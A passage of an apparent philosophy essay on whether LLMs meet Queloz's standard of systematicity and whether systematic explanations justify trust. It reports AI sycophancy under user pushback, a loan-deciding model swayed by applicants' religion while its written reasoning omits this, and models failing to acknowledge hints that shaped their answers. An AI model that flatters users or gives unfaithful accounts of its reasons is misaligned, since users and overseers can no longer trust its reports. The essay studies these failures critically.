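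Memory raises a separate problem. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Queloz cites tests by Maharana and colleagues (2024) and Huet and colleagues (2025) in which models remembered long exchanges and past episodes poorly. Both tests predate the models of 2026 and are weak evidence about them. But the problem doesn't depend on test scores, because a model with no access to last week's conversation cannot detect that it is contradicting what it said then. Any agreement between the two conversations has to come from its training. That may be enough to keep its answers about bird flu consistent, but it may not stop a companion chatbot that claimed on Monday to love the sea from later denying it.

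### Values

Values are a harder case than facts because it is less clear what a consistent model should converge on. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) claimed that LLMs have coherent preferences when they choose between pairs of statements, and that larger models are more coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes this using series of statements that differ in degree. For example, a model that chooses to prevent a broken finger over receiving some benefit should choose to prevent a broken leg over the same benefit at least as often. Reasoning made more difference than size, and with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% for coherence while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%.

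Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when LLMs judge what somebody else would want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, six LLMs estimated how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, she should pay $50 to swap the worse for the better. The models' estimates violated this kind of arithmetic persistently and by large amounts.

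Other evidence for stable values is weaker than it looks. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten models chose almost identically across everyday scenarios, with a correlation close to 1, but the models could all share the same incoherent preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that earlier methods found preferences robust to translation and rephrasing, but argues that they change with the setting in which a model works. Such changes are a fault if no principle explains them, but they can be justified. A judge may rightly weigh loyalty differently in court and at home, and under the three-parameter rule, models should adapt to their users.

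### Giving way to the user

Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes, as another failure of consistency. For example, a model might answer the same factual question differently for two people because one of them mentioned an opinion. Each conversation may be coherent in itself, so the fault appears only when someone compares them. Pres and colleagues consider the problem unsolved in deployed models, and note that OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o after users grew frustrated with its flattery.

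*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) applies pressure after the model has answered, with follow-ups such as "Think again", "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong". Queloz's definition of striving includes corrections made after outside feedback, but the model must be correcting a departure from systematicity. These follow-ups don't identify one, so a changed answer isn't enough to show striving.

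Suppose a model has told a nurse to give half the usual dose of the kidney drug to a patient at 40% of normal capacity. If she replies that the patient is on dialysis, the model should change its answer, because the same rule now gives a different result. If she replies only "You are wrong", she has pointed out no contradiction or gap. If the model then switches to a full dose, its answers become less systematic, because the new dose conflicts with the rule it just applied and with what it will tell a nurse who doesn't object. One can test for this by pressing the model for a lower dose instead. If it would have moved to a quarter dose just as readily, its answer depends on the user and not on the reasons.

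A stubborn model that ignores the news about dialysis isn't correcting anything either. Training for consistency doesn't automatically help. Pres and colleagues mention an experiment in which it made models built for research more sycophantic. This could happen, for example, if the training compares several wordings of a prompt that all contain the user's opinion, because a model can then answer consistently by always agreeing with the user.

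### Proofs that a computer has checked

The strongest evidence against the 2025 verdict comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. In August 2026, Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents finished in eleven days, with 13 million lines of code. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, many with Lean code.

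This is principled derivation on a far larger scale than in any earlier test of consistency. The Fermat proof is much longer than anything an LLM can process at once, yet its parts fit together without a gap. The agents also checked one another's statements and used a compiler to reject faulty steps, so they corrected errors as well as avoiding them. Within mathematics, this is close to what Queloz means by striving, and his definition does not exclude feedback from a compiler.

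The compiler does not check whether the formal theorem is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the compiler has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Still, whether a paper matches its formal proof is a matter of coherence that the compiler does not check.

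It is also unclear whether the proofs are parsimonious. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, think that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value", because mathematicians want concepts that they can reuse and connect across fields. This is a fair complaint about usefulness, but parsimony in Queloz's sense concerns the number of principles, not length. A derivation can run to millions of lines and still rest on a handful of axioms. The Fermat code would be less parsimonious if the agents had introduced many overlapping definitions where one would do.

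Success in mathematics doesn't carry over to subjects that have no compiler to check a model's answers. A model that can keep a proof consistent may still give conflicting advice about HTTPS, because nothing rejects the second answer for contradicting the first.

### Many mechanisms at once

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for systematic order inside the models. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and describe findings on each from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally.

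Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. The pattern therefore influences what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany the topic.

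State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a single move can flip many discs. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board and more on shortcuts.

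Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule. A small network learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it became almost perfect on new ones too. It had learned to represent each number *a* as an angle of 2π*ka*/113 on five circles, each with its own value of *k*, and to add angles with the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Each possible answer *c* gets a score that sums cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the five circles. For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, a whole number of turns on every circle, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. The correct answer gets the highest score because a wrong answer may score well on one circle but not on all five.

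This looks like parsimony, and the training encouraged it by penalising large connection strengths. But Beckmann and Queloz argue that full-sized LLMs usually run several different mechanisms in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms that work out the last digits. In logic, mechanisms that respond to an argument's content can override one that follows its form, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. They conclude that LLMs do not strive for parsimony as humans do.

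An LLM's answers can still be parsimonious, because the five dimensions apply to claims, and a model with a hundred mechanisms can state one simple rule. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on many shortcuts, but think people are better at overriding them than LLMs are. The mixture of mechanisms matters more for robustness than for parsimony. If one mechanism sets a drug's dose by kidney capacity and another by age, the model will seem to follow a single rule until it is given the case of a young patient with failing kidneys. The evidence comes from small networks and from models of 2024 and 2025, so it shows how such failures can arise but not how common they are in the models of late 2026.

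### A challenge without a pass mark

Queloz sets no fixed benchmark, because he thinks the systematicity we need varies with the model, its function and its users. This makes his verdict hard to confirm or overturn. If the challenge is to build networks with the dispositions in his definition, the best LLMs may largely have met it, at least for consistency and coherence. But no LLM or person will ever meet it if it requires reaching the ideal.

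Whether language models meet the hard challenge depends largely on how robust a "robust" disposition has to be. If a model gives unstable answers to about 3% of questions, a hospital ward could not accept that for drug doses, but someone chatting about the sea might never notice. The three-parameter rule explains why the two cases differ but doesn't set a threshold for either. To show that a model had met the challenge, a developer would also have to decide how many conversations to compare, how much parsimony to demand, and how often the model must catch its own mistakes. Until someone sets these standards, two people can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether LLMs have met the challenge.

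## Whether a systematic explanation is a reason to trust an output

A user has to decide whether to believe a particular answer even without an agreed standard for LLMs in general. Two of the five functions of systematization, the epistemological and the critical, are meant to help her decide. Queloz also bases his main claim about explainability on these two functions.

### Accepting claims and checking decisions

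The epistemological function of systematicity is to test a claim against what we already accept. If an LLM says that a patient on dialysis can take a full dose of the kidney drug, the nurse has reason to doubt it before she looks anything up, because it conflicts with what she knows about kidneys. Queloz quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who called this kind of testing "quality control of knowledge claims". He also cites Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who found that a field of ordinary thought typically becomes more systematic as it turns into an academic discipline.

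The test depends on the user's own beliefs, so it works worst for the people who most need help. A patient who knows nothing about kidneys has little to compare the answer with, and one who has been misinformed may reject a correct answer because it doesn't fit what they already believe.

Queloz says the critical function, exposing conflicts among beliefs, can work in two directions. A user can use a model to find conflicts in her own views, such as opposing inheritance tax because she thinks people may do what they like with their money, but wanting to ban gambling. She can also press the model to state its own principles and then look for conflicts among them.

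We already expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show how their decisions follow from general principles, so that others can check that they treat like cases alike. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and states that the applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income. She can reply that the true figure is 38%, and an auditor can check whether the model approved applicants at 45%. Neither could do this if the model only output "refused".

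### From explainability to systematicity

Queloz argues from these functions that the demand for explainability is part of the demand for systematicity. His reasoning can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. The basic problem of trust with an opaque model is whether to accept its output.
2. A key test of a claim is whether it fits into the wider system of things we take to be true.
3. Users therefore want a model to support its output with explanations that show how it fits.
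4. Not just any explanation will do. Explanations should agree with each other, support the output, and not need a new principle for every case.
5. What makes an explanation good is therefore that it is consistent, coherent, comprehensive, principled and parsimonious.
6. The demand for explainability is therefore part of the broader demand for systematicity.

The critical function gives a second argument for step 4. An explanation shows that a decision was fair only if it derives the decision from general principles and shows that the model applies them consistently.

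Step 4 is the most convincing. Queloz imagines an endlessly inventive AI that tells its users, "If you don't like my principles, I have others." A loan model of this kind might cite debt to one applicant, a short employment record to the next, and age to a third, choosing whatever supports a refusal. Every applicant would get an explanation, so the model would satisfy a rule that required only explanations. Queloz is right that people want more than this.

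Step 6 is more doubtful, because it follows only if systematicity covers everything people want from an explanation. Courts want witnesses to be consistent, but they also want them to have seen what they describe, so the demand for good testimony is not just part of a demand for consistency. Likewise, people want explanations to be true, and often want them to report what really produced the output, but neither requirement is among the five dimensions of systematicity.

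### Coherent but false

Queloz grants that coherence does not guarantee truth. He cites Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science who holds that the real test of a theory is whether it fits the observable evidence, however coherent it is. Queloz replies that scientists have to decide which claims to include in a theory before they can test the theory as a whole, and that they are guided in this decision by how well a claim fits with other claims.

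This reply is fair, but it gives coherence a modest role. A conflict with well-established facts is a strong reason to reject an answer, while a lack of conflict is a much weaker reason to accept one.

Queloz's companion article, *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), describes how a single error can spread through a system of beliefs. Suppose *P* and *Q* are both true. Then "*P* or not *Q*" is also true, because *P* is. Someone who comes to believe "not *P*" but keeps "*P* or not *Q*" has to conclude "not *Q*". Since *Q* could be any truth, one false belief can overturn any true one. Rescher named this Burley's principle, after a medieval philosopher. The believer could avoid this result by giving up "*P* or not *Q*" along with *P*, since *P* was her only reason for believing it. But logic alone doesn't determine which belief she should drop, so she also needs evidence.

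Queloz is more hopeful about a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Sooner or later, he argues, their story will conflict with something the detective has established independently. This is plausible if the detective investigates thoroughly. But asking an LLM to explain its answer further is like questioning the same witness again, and the model may build the same mistake into every reply. It would be better to check one of its claims against a source that doesn't depend on the model.

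### Coherent but unfaithful

An explanation can also be coherent and entirely true but unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what produced the output. This does not matter for a mathematical proof. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the steps that the Lean compiler checked, whether the Claude agents found them by insight or by luck.

A loan refusal is different because the applicant wants to know whether the stated reasons are why she was refused, as well as whether they would justify a refusal. Her debts may be high, and it may be sensible not to lend to people with high debts, but the model's decision may have depended on something its explanation left out.

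Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested for such hidden influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They asked seven LLMs to decide on loans, job interviews and university places. An automated system wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and the researchers recorded whether the decision changed and whether the model's written reasoning cited that feature as a reason.

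One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 (released in 2025), approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 loan applications when the text presented them as members of a minority religion. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of cases. In two versions of an application with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as a weakness outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

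The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these decisions may have changed by chance. A missing reference to religion therefore does not prove that religion decided any particular case. But chance should change about as many decisions in each direction, and the imbalance was far too large to be due to chance.

The result partly supports Queloz. Anyone who saw both explanations of the same debt ratio would notice that they conflict, and the critical function is meant to expose such conflicts. Comparing many cases can therefore reveal an unfaithful explanation. If a stated rule correctly predicted the model's decision on every possible application, no hidden factor could make a decision differ from the rule's prediction.

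In practice the applicant sees only one explanation, and such a rule may not be available. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues that no explanation of a practical, well-performing AI system can be both interpretable to people and completely faithful to the system's whole behaviour. But the applicant needs only a faithful account of a single decision, which this argument does not rule out.

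Queloz goes too far when he writes that systematization lets others verify that a decision is "based on the right kind of supporting considerations". A systematic explanation can show that good reasons for the decision exist, but it cannot by itself show that the decision was based on them. His definition of rational opacity covers both how an output came about and why we should accept it, and systematicity mainly helps with the second. This objection comes from applying research on a related question to his argument, not from a published critic of his.

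Estimates of how often models' stated reasoning is unfaithful depend on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined cases in which a hint in the prompt had influenced a model's answer, and found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of them. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had found 39%. The newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. Even in the newer study, DeepSeek-R1 failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the cases.

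*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from models' written reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, it changed for fewer than 18% of steps. In o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, it changed for between 74% and 88% of steps on five of six tasks, but for only 24% on medical questions. A step that can be removed without changing the answer may still be a true report, since a model may have more than one route to an answer. Even when every step is necessary, there may be other influences, so a decision could depend on each line of the model's calculation of the applicant's debts and also on her religion.

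### Looking inside the model

If a model's written reasons can leave out what mattered, an investigator could study its inner mechanisms instead. Researchers at Anthropic have amplified a model's internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. An investigator could similarly look for a pattern that responds to religion, suppress it, and see whether the loan decision changes.

A model's inner mechanisms also matter for predicting when it will fail. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. Her research found that reasoning models could do very well on carefully designed visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. Such shortcuts may stop working when the puzzles change, and a high score doesn't reveal this risk.

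Judging from his article, Queloz would probably reply that users and developers need different things. He had already drawn this contrast in the abstract of his earlier draft, which mentions what end-users need "as opposed to developers". A loan applicant could do little with a list of activity patterns. She needs reasons she can understand and contest, while developers can study the mechanisms on her behalf. He could add that studying the mechanism might show that religion affected the decision, but showing that it shouldn't have requires a principle about what lenders may consider.

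The reply is right about the form an explanation for users should take. But the applicant, as much as the developer, also needs to know that the stated reasons were the real ones. More systematic text cannot show this, so somebody has to check the model. Checking may not require access to the model's inner workings, since Arcuschin and colleagues only changed the inputs and compared the outputs, which a regulator could do too. The conclusion in step 6 should therefore be restricted to say that systematicity covers much of what people want from explanations, but not faithfulness.

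### Where the truth may not form a system

The argument so far depends on the assumption that true claims fit together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relied on the same assumption in a 2024 interview when he explained how LLMs might overcome gaps and errors in their training data. He said there is a "relatively simple web of truth", while lies are disconnected from everything else. In the companion article, Queloz asks whether true claims fit together in every field.

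He illustrates the idea with an example from Rescher. Imagine a three-by-three grid with a single *x*, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Among the truths about it are:

- there is exactly one *x*;
- it is not in the first row;
- it is not in the third row;
- it is not in the third column;
- it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

If the fourth truth is missing, it still follows from the others, because the first three place the *x* in the middle row and the last excludes the only square where that row meets the third column. An LLM could in principle fill gaps in its training data in the same way, but only if enough of the other truths remain. Rescher's full list adds that the *x* is not in the second column and not on a diagonal. Without the fourth and fifth truths, the rest of the list would still allow both the left-hand and the right-hand square.

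Queloz argues that ethics may not offer this kind of help. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which can conflict, and that no common scale or general rule settles every conflict. If a lie would spare a friend's feelings, honesty counts against it and kindness counts in favour. At least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be wrong, but a person can be right to hold both of two conflicting values, and someone who tells the truth may rightly regret the hurt it causes. Queloz calls a field like this asystematic. An LLM that lacks a judgement about honesty and kindness may be unable to work one out from its other moral knowledge, and coherence is a weaker guide to whether its answer is right.

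Queloz describes such truths as both inconsistent and incoherent, but "inconsistent" is questionable, because "honesty counts against the lie" and "kindness counts in favour of it" do not contradict each other. We just cannot infer from them which matters more. This weaker point is enough for his argument, because a model fills gaps by inference. The argument also depends on pluralism, which utilitarians reject because they hold that all values come down to one, usually some form of well-being or preference satisfaction. If they are right, ethics could be as systematic as geography. Even on a pluralist view, many moral judgements support each other. Someone who knows that it is wrong to break a promise for a trivial convenience can judge many similar cases.

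This seems to be in tension with the critical function, because Queloz expects hospital ethics committees to apply principles consistently even though they deal with conflicts of values. The two positions are compatible if consistency serves a different purpose in ethics. A hospital may be unable to prove that urgency matters more than waiting time when it allocates kidneys for transplant. But once it has chosen that priority, it should apply it to every patient, because arbitrary treatment would harm some of them. A systematic explanation can then help show that a decision was fair, without giving much evidence that the priority was correct.

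Queloz also concludes that people cannot hand their practical decisions over to AI. Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting can ask a model to list everything that bears on the choice, but she still has to judge what matters most to her. Even if the model was trained on her past values, she has to decide whether to follow its advice. Queloz admits that she would need her own judgement even if all values fitted together, though conflicts between values make it more important.

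In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, a commentary on the companion article, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger (2025) argued that the personal nature of such decisions counts against personalised AI advisors and in favour of generalist ones. Queloz (2025) took up her argument in a four-page reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, but added that asystematicity limits generalist advisors too. The companion article suggests, for instance, that a generalist advisor can list the considerations that bear on a choice but cannot settle which matters most to the person choosing.

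### Reception

There appears to be no published reply devoted to "Explainability Through Systematicity". Discussion has centred on Queloz's other work. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, for example, answers a commentary in which Queloz doubted that personalisation protects users from manipulation.

Eponon and colleagues discuss the companion article and the exchange with Leuenberger. They attribute the difficulty Queloz found in ethics to the fact that current AI architectures in general do not favor systematicity. But by systematicity they mainly mean the ability to recombine familiar parts, whereas Queloz asks whether the truths of a field support one another. Even an architecture that recombined ideas flawlessly could not infer a general ranking of honesty and kindness if none exists.

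*Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes neural networks that would do the work of an entire computer, and it cites the *Minds and Machines* article in passing. It cites Queloz for the requirement that such a machine should keep behaving consistently unless someone explicitly reprograms it. This is a different kind of consistency from Queloz's, because a machine that contradicted itself in the same way every day would meet the requirement.
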